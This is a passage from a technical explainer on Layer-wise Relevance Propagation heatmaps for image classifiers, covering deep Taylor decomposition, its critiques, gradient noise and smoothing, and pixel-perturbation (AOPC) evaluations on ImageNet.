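The total is 2 every time. At the root (−1, 1), however, $h_2$ is off and the score's slopes are (1, 1), so expanding there gives 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The root point therefore has to lie in the same linear region as the input, which is the set of inputs around it where the slopes stay the same.

An image has far more than two dimensions, so there are far more roots, and few of them resemble a photograph. Samek and colleagues warn that networks can behave erratically at points even slightly outside the range of natural images, which makes the resulting heatmaps noisy. Finding the nearest root takes an iterative search that may fail, and Montavon and colleagues found that such searches took too much computation for CaffeNet. Linear regions also shrink as networks get deeper, and Sixt and Landgraf (2022)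 point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

In a ReLU network without biases, a root next to zero is always easy to reach, because scaling the image down towards zero stays in the same linear region. Expanding at this root gives gradient × input. But an almost blank image is a poor comparison for most pictures. When Montavon and colleagues tried this root on handwritten digits in their 2017 tutorial, 38% of the total relevance was negative, far more than they thought the pixels justified.

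### Expanding one neuron at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single expansion with one for each neuron. Suppose neuron $j$ holds a relevance equal to its activation times a positive constant, $R_j = a_j c_j$. As a function of the neuron's inputs, this relevance is

$$R_j = c_j \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

which is just a rescaled ReLU neuron. It has two linear pieces, one flat and one sloping, so its root points are easy to find. The derivation requires the bias $b_j$ to be zero or negative.

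To find a root, one turns down all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction $t$ and leaves the others alone. The neuron's sum falls from $z_j$ to $z_j - t z_j^+$, where $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions. It reaches zero at $t = z_j / z_j^+$. This fraction is never above one, because negative contributions and a negative bias can only make $z_j$ smaller than $z_j^+$. Just before the neuron switches off, its slope with respect to input $i$ is still $c_j w_{ij}$, and an input with a positive weight has moved by $t a_i$. Its term in the expansion is therefore

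$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = c_j w_{ij}^+ \cdot \frac{z_j}{z_j^+}\, a_i = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\, R_j,$$

which is the z+ rule. Inputs with negative weights haven't moved, so they get nothing.

Other directions of search lead to other rules. Neuron $h_2$ of the small network receives 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. If it held a relevance of 1, the rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Reference point | Distance from (1, 2) | To $x_1$ | To $x_2$ |
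|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 1 | −0.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.33, 1.33) | 0.94 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| z+ rule | (0.5, 2) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| $w^2$ rule | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The $w^2$ rule uses the root nearest the data and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The reference point of LRP-ε is not quite a root, because the neuron still has an activation of 0.5 there, which is the half of the relevance that ε absorbs. Samek and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP-0 heatmaps of deep networks to the position of the LRP-0 root, which lies at the origin, far from the data. Adding ε moves the reference point closer.

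Pixels need a rule of their own, since they can be negative after the usual subtraction of the average colour. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule keeps the root point within the permitted range, from a lowest value $l_i$ to a highest value $h_i$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(z_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\, R_j.$$

It compares a pixel with its darkest possible value where the weight is positive and with its brightest possible value where the weight is negative. A pixel value of zero therefore no longer has to mean that nothing is there.

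For networks with a single hidden layer, no positive biases and an output that simply adds up the hidden activations, Montavon and colleagues proved that the z+, $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rules conserve relevance and never make it negative. (For the z+ rule the inputs must not be negative either.)

LRP-αβ corresponds to a root point only with α = 1 and β = 0, according to Samek and colleagues, so the derivation does not cover α = 2 and β = 1, the setting Montavon and colleagues preferred on handwritten digits. That setting made 5% of the relevance negative and marked details such as the broken upper loop of an 8. With α = 3, the negative share rose to 30% and seemed randomly placed. Montavon and colleagues still recommended the rules with a Taylor derivation as the default, and α = 2 when negative relevance is needed or the heatmap looks too diffuse.

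### One layer down

So far the argument covers one neuron whose relevance is its activation times a constant. At the output this is true, with a constant of 1. To continue, the relevance that arrives one layer down must have the same form. Under the z+ rule it is $R_i = a_i c_i$ with

$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, a_j c_j.$$

This factor contains activations, so it is not constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that it is nearly constant, because $a_i$ affects it only through two nested sums, where $a_i$ is one of many terms. If so, the same step can be repeated layer by layer down to the pixels. Samek and colleagues make the same argument for LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ.

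The small network does little to dilute the effect. The factor for $h_1$ is the score divided by $h_1$, or 0.67 at the input (1, 2). Halving $x_1$ switches off $h_2$ and raises the factor to 1. A single activation would matter much less in a wide layer, but the dilution argument doesn't cover the search for a root point, which reduces all the inputs with positive weights together.

Montavon and colleagues tested the shortcut of assuming a constant on a network that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. For comparison, they trained a small extra model to predict the relevance of first-layer neurons from the activations below and the relevance above. Both methods gave heatmaps of similar quality. The shortcut conserved relevance fully, and the trained model almost did. An ordinary Taylor expansion of the same network lost relevance and gave noisy, incomplete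 heatmaps. These results give the shortcut some support, though the network had only two layers of ReLUs.

### The objections of Sixt and Landgraf

Sixt and Landgraf investigated why the z+ rule can produce the same heatmap for different classes, and they concluded that the theory behind it is unsound. Their central objection is that the true relevance of a hidden neuron depends on every layer above it, so it changes slope wherever any neuron in those layers switches on or off. They proved that a valid root point must stay within the linear region of all those layers together. Working layer by layer therefore gives no more freedom to choose a root point than the single expansion did. Treating $c_j$ as a constant hides this problem, because the only change in slope left is the neuron's own.

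To see whether root points stay in the right region, they built a network of three layers with ten neurons each and random weights, and computed the root points for 1,000 inputs. If a root point is valid, the network has the same gradient there as at the input. Every rule they tested produced some invalid root points. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the gradients matched at only 38.7% of root points. At 13.9%, the network's output was exactly the same as for the original input, so the root point had removed nothing. They left the network untrained because a single counterexample refutes a general guarantee. The experiment provides one, but it doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are in a trained image classifier.

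The restriction on biases doesn't guarantee a valid root either. A neuron with a bias of −1 is zero when all its inputs are zero, but its slope there is also zero, so an expansion at that point yields no relevance to distribute.

Their other objection is that the theory lets the user choose the root points. If these stay fixed within each linear region, Sixt and Landgraf proved, the whole procedure reduces to

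$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is gradient × input measured from a different starting point, although the method was meant to improve on the gradient. If the root points instead move with the input, as they do under the z+ rule, their own derivatives enter the result. Since nothing in the theory limits those derivatives, a suitable choice of root points can justify any heatmap.

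The table for $h_2$ shows this freedom. Montavon and colleagues want a root that is close to the data and has no negative activations. The $w^2$ root meets both conditions and is slightly closer than the z+ root. But the nearest permitted root can be hard to find in general, so they search only along one convenient line, which gives the z+ root.

Samek and colleagues had earlier defended the framework by arguing that expansions between adjacent layers are simple and that LRP rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined". This defence is fair for a single neuron, where the derivation is exact once $c_j$ is fixed. For a deep network, it depends on $c_j$ being nearly constant, which neither side has measured on a large trained classifier. Smooth activation functions would remove the linear regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer then adds a further order of derivatives.

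### Axioms

Another way to judge a rule is to list the properties an explanation should have and check them. Shapley values are the only solution to a list of four such axioms, and Sixt and Landgraf object that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, collect the axioms in use across the field. Five of them are useful for comparing LRP-0 with the z+ rule:

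- Completeness: the relevances add up to the difference between the score and a baseline score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same heatmap.
- Sensitivity-(b): an input that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: the heatmap of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their heatmaps.
- Continuity: the heatmap doesn't jump when the image changes slightly.

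Sarpong and Commey show that conservation in every layer implies completeness with a baseline score of zero. In ReLU networks without biases, LRP-0 and the z+ rule are therefore complete for positive scores, while LRP-ε isn't. Sarpong and Commey also write that gradient × input is complete only for linear models, which is too strict because it equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks without biases. In the small network, its values of −1 and 3 add up to the score.

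Two small networks show where the z+ rule fails. The first computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. For non-negative inputs, both outputs equal $x_1$. At (1, 2), LRP-0 gives (1, 0) for both networks. The z+ rule gives (1, 0) for the first but (0.33, 0.67) for the second, so most of the relevance goes to $x_2$, which has no effect on the output. This breaks implementation invariance and sensitivity-(b). The rule also breaks linearity. At the same input, it assigns (1, 2) to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and (1, 0) to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, but (0.67, 1.33) to their difference, where linearity requires (0, 2).

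LRP-0 meets these three axioms in ReLU networks because the gradient does, but it fails continuity. Its heatmap jumps when a neuron switches on or off, while the z+ rule's heatmap doesn't, as Gibaru and Nyiri prove for networks of ReLU and max-pooling neurons. With max-pooling, the heatmap from any of the rules can jump when a different neuron becomes the largest in its window.

### Relevance as transport

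Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules without root points or an assumed constant. They treat relevance as a quantity to be moved from the output to the pixels, as in optimal transport theory. The z+ rule corresponds to a random walk that starts at the class score and moves backward through the network. At each neuron, the walk steps to an input with a probability equal to that input's share of the positive contributions. A pixel's relevance is the score times the probability that the walk ends there. In the small network, the walk always goes to $h_1$, then to $x_1$ with probability 1/3 or to $x_2$ with probability 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities by the score of 2 gives relevances of 0.67 and 1.33, as before.

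By the theorem described earlier, the z+ flow has zero relative entropy to these step probabilities. LRP-0 needs an extension of relative entropy to negative numbers, since its "probabilities" at the output would be 1.5 and −0.5. The theorem is rigorous but modest, because relative entropy is zero only when two sets of proportions are identical, so the optimum copies the proportions chosen as the reference.

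The framework yields a new rule when it compares the amount flowing along each connection instead of the proportions at each neuron. The best conserving flow is then no longer a copy of the reference and is computed iteratively. Gibaru and Nyiri call this rule Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. On VGG-16, its heatmaps followed the edges and textures that the lower layers detect.

With the transport view, we can also find which hidden neurons carry the evidence from one part of an image by considering only the walks that end in that part. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and relevance reached the two mostly through different channels of the network.

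Gibaru and Nyiri also tested their version of LRP-αβ in which α grows with a neuron's activity. A neuron at 80% of the highest value in its layer sends 80% of its relevance to the inputs that raised it and 20% to those that lowered it. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, this rule had the highest faithfulness score of the rules they tested, while the z+ rule lost part of the output. The theorem applies equally to any other proportions, so the support for these comes from the measurement.

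## ImageNet photographs explained by LRP and by gradients

Several LRP rules are in use, and each gives a different heatmap for the same photograph. For the scooter on the empty street, Samek and colleagues compare the gradient map with an LRP heatmap computed with α = 2 and β = 1. The gradient map is much noisier and has high values on the bare road. The LRP heatmap has relevance only on structures that look like parts of a scooter.

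### What LRP marked

The largest set of early examples comes from Bach and colleagues, who ran the ready-made Caffe network on photographs of ImageNet categories. They took the photographs from Wikimedia Commons because ImageNet's own images raise licensing problems. For each photograph they computed three heatmaps, one with ε = 0.01, one with ε = 100, and one with α = 2 and β = 1.

In the photograph of a rooster, relevance is high on the comb and parts of the feathers. In a photograph of a black widow spider, it is high on the red markings, as one would expect, and on parts of the legs. It is also high on the head, which people hardly notice. Bach and colleagues saw the same pattern in other photographs of black widows, so it is probably not specific to one image.

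The tabby cat's fur is relevant, but so is the road under the cat, which has a similar colour and texture. The network may therefore be recognising tabby cats partly by texture. For the bag-of-words cat classifier in the same paper, wood and plaster that resembled fur also had positive relevance. Confirming this explanation for the tabby photograph would require replacing the road with another surface and checking whether the score falls.

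In the photograph of an espresso cup, the rim and handle have high relevance and the coffee has some. The sweets beside the cup have equally clear edges but very little relevance. Bach and colleagues attribute this to the sweets' grey colour, which does not match espresso.

The lower layers of a network like CaffeNet work much like edge and texture detectors, so a heatmap might simply trace every strong edge in the image. To check this, Bach and colleagues chose pictures full of strong edges, including one of a table lamp in front of boldly patterned wallpaper. The wallpaper is the most striking thing in the photograph, but it received only small relevances, as did the borders they had added to make the images square.

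LRP failed on two photographs of toilet paper, where the heatmaps didn't single out anything recognisable. The network's score for "toilet paper" was low in both, and Bach and colleagues attribute the failure to the classifier. That explanation is plausible but hard to establish from two pictures.

Heatmaps of the same photograph can also differ between networks. Samek and colleagues compared heatmaps of an animal photograph for CaffeNet and GoogleNet, a deeper and more accurate network. GoogleNet's heatmap was sparser and concentrated on the face, and they saw the same difference in many other animal photographs.

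The people who developed LRP picked all these examples. In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues had less freedom to choose, because they showed the first eight images of each data set. On the ImageNet photographs, the gradient maps were again noisier and less sparse than the LRP heatmaps.

### Why gradient maps have isolated bright spots

In a ReLU network, the gradient can be high where nothing relevant is present, because an active neuron passes the gradient on in full even when its activation is weak. For example, if a patch of road barely activates a neuron that responds to wheels, the neuron passes the gradient on just as it would for a real wheel, and the pixels of the road patch get large derivatives.

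The ReLUs also make the gradient change abruptly, since a tiny change to the image can switch many of them on or off at once. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *SmoothGrad* on Inception v3, another ImageNet network. They computed gradients for images along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with imperceptible noise added. The network classified all these images correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in each image.

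Deeper networks have more switches, and their gradients at nearby inputs are less similar. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) isolated this effect in networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLU neurons per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

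Their explanation counts the routes that two inputs share. Typically, half the neurons in a layer are active for a given input and a quarter are active for both inputs. So only half of the neurons that carry the first input's gradient also carry the second's. After $L$ layers, the shared fraction of routes, and with it the correlation between the two gradients, is

$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

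For ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. Residual networks, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, lose correlation much more slowly. For a residual network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.7 if each block's contribution is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 if it isn't.

These figures don't apply directly to CaffeNet or VGG-16. The proof covers fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The assumption that a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs also holds best with batch normalisation, which neither network uses. Two nearly identical photographs also share far more active neurons than two typical inputs do. But there is some direct evidence from a trained network. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive frames of a video of an athlete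 lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself.

The way people draw gradient maps adds to the spottiness. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile because a few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, and the map can come out almost entirely black if those pixels set the colour scale.

Most gradient maps also drop the sign of the derivative. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made ImageNet maps clearer, and they suggest this is because the sign depends on the colours in the picture. A dark ball on a bright background has negative derivatives, because brightening the ball would make it harder to see, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. The sign is therefore a poor guide to whether a pixel is evidence for the class, but a map without signs can't show evidence against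 the class at all.

### What the LRP rules do about it

LRP can keep the sign because it multiplies by the pixel's value. If pixel values are measured from the average colour, the dark ball's values and derivatives are both negative and the white ball's are both positive, so the products are positive for both balls. But as Smilkov and colleagues point out, multiplying by the input can't highlight a black ball if zero stands for black.

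Weighting by activations should also help with the empty street, since a neuron that barely responds to the road holds little relevance. How much of this advantage survives in the layer below depends on the rule. Take two neurons that both feed the class score with a weight of 1, so that each holds a relevance equal to its activation. The weak one receives contributions of 5 and −4.9 and has an activation of 0.1. The strong one receives 50 and −10 and has an activation of 40. The rules pass down the following messages:

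| Rule | Weak neuron | Strong neuron |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 and −4.9 | 50 and −10 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | 4.55 and −4.45 | 49.99 and −10.00 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 100 | 0.005 and −0.005 | 14.29 and −2.86 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.2 and −0.1 | 80 and −40 |
| z+ rule | 0.1 and 0 | 40 and 0 |

Under LRP-0, the weak neuron has a relevance of only 0.1 but passes down almost fifty times that amount in both positive and negative relevance. This happens because LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input, so it keeps the gradient's noise in a deep network. Samek and colleagues therefore advise using it only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of an image classifier.

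An ε of 0.01 hardly changes this, so the heatmaps that Bach and colleagues made with that setting should be close to gradient × input. Where they look better than a plain gradient saliency map, much of the improvement must come from multiplying the gradient by the pixel values and keeping the sign.

A large ε does suppress the weak neuron. Compared with LRP-0, it multiplies every message from neuron $j$ by

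$$\frac{|z_j|}{|z_j| + \varepsilon},$$

which with ε = 100 is 0.001 for the weak neuron and 0.29 for the strong one. The factor also approaches zero gradually as a neuron switches off, so the backward signal no longer jumps.

The separate denominators in LRP-αβ and the z+ rule have a similar effect, keeping every message within α times the neuron's relevance. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, extend this limit to a whole network. Their bound for the gradient grows with the size of the weights in every layer, but their bound for LRP-αβ doesn't depend on the weights. They compare the rule to gradient clipping, which caps gradients during training.

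The bound's usefulness depends on β. If the output has a relevance of 1, the pixel relevances add up to at most 1 when β = 0. When β = 1, the bound on the positive relevance is $2^{2n-1}$ for $n$ layers, or about two billion for the 16 layers of VGG-16. This theorem does little to explain why heatmaps made with α = 2 and β = 1 look reasonable in practice.

### Comparing the three settings

The three heatmaps of each photograph differ as expected from the table. The heatmap with ε = 0.01 has the finest grain and the most negative relevance. The one with ε = 100 is coarser and has less negative relevance, and the one with α = 2 and β = 1 is mostly positive.

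Bach and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of ε. When a class has a positive score, the relevances in each layer add up to a positive number, so the neurons with large sums probably hold mostly positive relevance. Much of the negative relevance comes from neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, like the weak one in the table. A large ε removes these neurons' messages, and the remaining relevance is largely positive. The fine grain also disappears, because it consists largely of adjacent positive and negative pixels. Bach and colleagues checked this on a few images and don't claim that it always holds.

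Smoothing the picture this way loses relevance. With ε = 100, even the strong neuron passes on only 11.4 of its 40 units. After several layers with such losses, the pixel relevances may add up to a tiny part of the score. The heatmap doesn't show this, because its colours are relative to the largest value in the image.

LRP-αβ has a different drawback. With α = 2 and β = 1, the ratio of negative to positive messages is always one to two for neurons with contributions of both signs. The strong neuron's negative input contributed only a fifth as much as its positive one, but it receives half as much relevance. The blue areas in such a heatmap may mark the right places, but their intensity is a poor measure of how strong the counter-evidence was.

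Samek and colleagues recommend favouring positive contributions in the convolutional layers. They argue that after so many nonlinear steps, it is often impossible to say whether a single pixel helped or hurt the classification. Favouring positive contributions assigns relevance to groups of neighbouring pixels instead, which they consider more practical. For their heatmap of a rooster, they used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers, and the heatmap showed the head and comb as most relevant.

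Two experiments tested whether these rules also make heatmaps steadier. Montavon and colleagues slid a handwritten 2 across the input of a network and explained the score at each position. The gradient map and gradient × input changed abruptly, while LRP with the rules from deep Taylor decomposition changed fairly smoothly. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) added slight random noise to images and correlated the heatmaps of the original and noisy versions. Gradient maps changed the most and LRP heatmaps noticeably less. Even in a network modified to make its explanations more stable, the correlation was 0.73 for the gradient and 0.98 for LRP. Stability alone doesn't make a heatmap correct, since a method that ignored the network could be perfectly stable.

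### Averaging the gradient instead

One can also leave the backward pass alone and average out the noise. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients of the class score $S_c$:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The gradient of the small network from the worked example jumps at a switch. With $x_2 = 2$, it is (−1, 1.5) at $x_1 = 0.51$ and (1, 1) at $x_1 = 0.49$. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 changes these gradients to about (−0.04, 1.26) and (0.04, 1.24), so the jump almost disappears.

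On ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got good results when the noise level σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. In 200 randomly chosen images, they found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, with the greatest improvement for objects on a uniform background. SmoothGrad needs 50 backward passes for 50 samples, while LRP needs one.

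Integrated gradients, which averages along a path instead, also multiplies by the difference between the image and the reference image $\tilde{x}$ where the path starts:

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + t\,(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, dt.$$

If the reference image has a score of zero, the values add up to the score, as relevances do. In a ReLU network without biases, the path from zero to the image stays in one linear region, where the gradient is constant. With zero as the reference, integrated gradients therefore equals gradient × input and has the same jumps. Biases or a different reference image make the gradients vary along the path, and then averaging them can help. Smilkov and colleagues also found SmoothGrad maps more coherent than those of integrated gradients, and adding noise improved integrated gradients.

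The same averaging works for LRP. Binder and colleagues show that the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples for both kinds of heatmap, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Larger weights worsen the guaranteed accuracy for gradients but not for LRP-αβ.

Nobody has established that the speckle is a nuisance, though all of these methods treat it as one. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels might affect the network's output. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps, still describes the question as open. A cleaner heatmap is easier to read, but whether it is also more faithful to the network has to be measured.

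### From scattered pixels to regions

LRP heatmaps can be speckled too. Li, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond saliency*, applied LRP with the ε rule to AlexNet's classifications of ImageNet validation images. In the heatmap for a photograph correctly classified as "grand piano", the piano had relevance, but so many pixels elsewhere also had it, especially above the piano, that the piano was hard to make out.

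Li and colleagues therefore added a second step to turn the pixels into what they call attention areas. They treated the heatmap as an image and ran it through an existing saliency detector, a program designed to predict where people will look.

1. Compare the patch around each pixel with other patches in the heatmap. The dissimilarity is the difference in colour, divided by a term that grows with the distance between the patches.
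2. Find the patches most similar to it. If even these are very different, the pixel gets a high value.
3. Repeat this at half and a quarter of the scale and average the results.
4. Treat pixels with values above 0.8 as centres of attention, and reduce the values of other pixels according to their distance from the nearest centre.

The filter gives low values to dots scattered across a heatmap because they resemble one another, while a distinctive cluster stands out. For the grand piano, all the bright pixels left after filtering were on the instrument. AlexNet labelled a photograph of a man, a horse and a horse trailer "sorrel", after the horse's colour. The bright pixels in the filtered heatmap covered the horse and the man's hair, which resembled the horse's coat.

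Li and colleagues also used the filtered maps to study mistakes. AlexNet classified a red coach parked in front of some buildings as a cinema, while VGG-16 classified it correctly. AlexNet's map covered both the coach and the buildings, while VGG-16's covered only the coach. They infer that AlexNet mistook the coach for the sign above a cinema entrance. The map is consistent with this, but it shows only which areas were relevant, not what the network identified them as.

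To measure the improvement, Li and colleagues also ran the saliency detector on the original photographs and used the results as a stand-in for human attention. They then compared each kind of heatmap with these reference maps using an index of structural similarity. Over 500 images, the filtered maps scored on average 1.70 times as high as the raw LRP heatmaps. The index rose from 0.28 to 0.50 for a photograph of a parachute, and from 0.05 to 0.08 for one of a rabbit half hidden in bushes.

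This is weak evidence that the filtered maps explain the network better. Some of the resemblance arises because the same program produced both the filtered maps and the reference maps, and the index doesn't measure the network's behaviour. Li and colleagues also assumed that the relevant pixels should lie on the piano. If a network uses the road under a cat, a filter that tends to keep compact objects may remove a correct part of the explanation.

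The examples show that LRP-ε alone, applied throughout AlexNet, may not identify a region of interest. The filter that did identify one took between 40 and 200 seconds per image, far longer than LRP itself. If someone knows in advance which region matters, they can add up the relevances over that region instead, which is faster.

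## Destroying the highest-ranked regions in 5,040 ImageNet images

If a heatmap marks the pixels a network relied on, destroying those pixels should make the class score fall quickly. Pixel flipping tests this. Bach and colleagues used it on the blank paper around handwritten threes and fours. They also flipped both ink and paper, starting with the most relevant pixels. On average over all ten digits, the true digit's score again fell fast, and another digit eventually overtook it.

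They tested negative relevance in a similar way. They computed heatmaps for the class "8" on images of a 3 and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against an 8. After an intermediate number of flips, the network classified the threes as eights. Turning fours into nines worked less well. The flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

Bach and colleagues acknowledged that their method has a slight advantage on digits, because networks learn them well and probably rely on the same strokes as people. Photographs are also harder to damage, since no single replacement colour hides every object. A grey box may mask a flower, but it barely changes a grey road or a koala's fur.

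### Random squares in photographs

Samek and colleagues got around this in 2015 by filling small squares with random values. They counted a region as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so they didn't want a filler that suits one kind of object. For each photograph and each heatmap, the test runs as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap for the class the network predicts.
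2. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the squares by the heatmap.
3. Replace every pixel in the top-ranked square with random values and record the new class score.
4. Go on to the next square in the ranking, until 100 squares are gone.
5. Do all this ten times with fresh random values and average the results.

One square covers 0.157% of the image, so 100 squares destroy 15.7% of it. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections. They explained CaffeNet's predictions for the ILSVRC2012 images. The other two collections, MIT Places and SUN397, contain scenes instead of single objects, and a network trained on MIT Places classified both. Two configurations of the test took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

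They compared gradient saliency maps, deconvolution, LRP and a random order of the squares. For LRP they used ε = 0.01, ε = 100, and α = 2 with β = 1, the same three settings that Bach and colleagues had used on ImageNet photographs.

Deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus, sends a signal backward through the network much as the gradient does, but at each ReLU it lets through only positive signals, regardless of whether the neuron was active in the forward pass. It therefore loses all negative evidence. Apart from the choice of class, the map depends on the particular image only through the max-pooling layers, which record where each maximum was. In a digit network without pooling, the LRP heatmaps followed each digit's slant, while the deconvolution maps didn't adapt to the individual digit.

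### The area over the perturbation curve

To get one number from 100 recorded scores, Samek and colleagues average the drops. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after $k$ squares have gone, and let $L$ be the number of steps. The area over the perturbation curve is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero.

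Suppose an image has a score of 10 and three squares, A, B and C. Destroying A lowers the score by 3 points, B by 2 and C by 1, regardless of the order.

| Order | Score after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Sum of drops | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 | 3.5 |
| Random, on average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 | 2.5 |

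Every order ends at a score of 4, but the AOPC is higher if the large drops come early. Samek and colleagues plot the difference from random order, which here is 0.5 for the best ranking and −0.5 for the worst. A negative difference means that random order finds the important squares sooner.

The AOPC also depends on the network. Samek and colleagues measured it while training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and found that it correlated with the network's accuracy. Comparing heatmap methods therefore requires using the same network for each method, as they did within each collection.

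### The ranking on the three collections

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second, well above random order. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ, though Samek and colleagues expected the two to perform similarly with tuned parameters. The ranking didn't change when they left on dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random.

Gradient saliency maps performed worst. They did better than random order on MIT Places, at least in the first steps, but worse than random order on SUN397. The network that classified both collections had been trained only on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images lie in a part of the input space where training had not shaped the network properly, so its gradients there mean little. They also point out that a gradient describes one specific change to the pixels, while the test measures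 which squares matter under any change. Replacing a pixel with random colours can therefore have little effect even when its derivative is large.

All methods beat random order by a larger margin on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene collections. In a photograph of a cluttered kitchen, nearly every square holds some evidence for "kitchen", so even a random order soon destroys something important. A photograph of a single animal has more background that the network doesn't need.

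### File size and entropy

Samek and colleagues also wanted heatmaps to be concise, marking the relevant parts of the image and nothing else. They measured this by saving the heatmaps as image files, since compression works well on large uniform areas and badly on noise. The average sizes for ILSVRC2012 were:

| Heatmap | PNG | JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | 177 KB | 22 KB |
| Deconvolution | 164 KB | 18 KB |
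| LRP | 154 KB | 13 KB |

The LRP files were 13% smaller than the gradient files as PNGs and 41% smaller as JPEGs. The order was the same on the scene collections, and it held for almost every image as well as the averages.

The LRP heatmaps also had the lowest entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels of an image use the available brightness levels. If $p_k$ is the fraction of pixels at level $k$, the entropy is

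$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

An image that uses all 256 levels equally often has an entropy of 8 bits. If 90% of the pixels share one level and the rest use eight others equally often, the entropy is only 0.77 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. Shuffling does make the compressed file larger, because neighbouring pixels no longer resemble each other. Together, the two measures suggest that LRP heatmaps have fewer strongly coloured pixels, arranged in a more orderly way.

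However, neither measure involves the network. Reversing the sign of every relevance turns a heatmap into the opposite explanation, but its entropy stays the same and its file size hardly changes. A single red dot in the middle of every photograph would score better than LRP on both measures. Conciseness is an advantage only if the heatmap also does well on a test of faithfulness, such as the AOPC.

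In a later experiment, tuning LRP made its heatmaps sparser but not more faithful. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to choose the parameters of LRP-ε for each layer when explaining VGG-16's predictions on ImageNet. The search raised the sparseness score from 0.49 for LRP-0 to 0.72, the highest in the paper's comparison. Even when the search aimed for faithfulness, the faithfulness score was only 0.058, compared with 0.086 for LRP-0.

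### Damage the network has never seen

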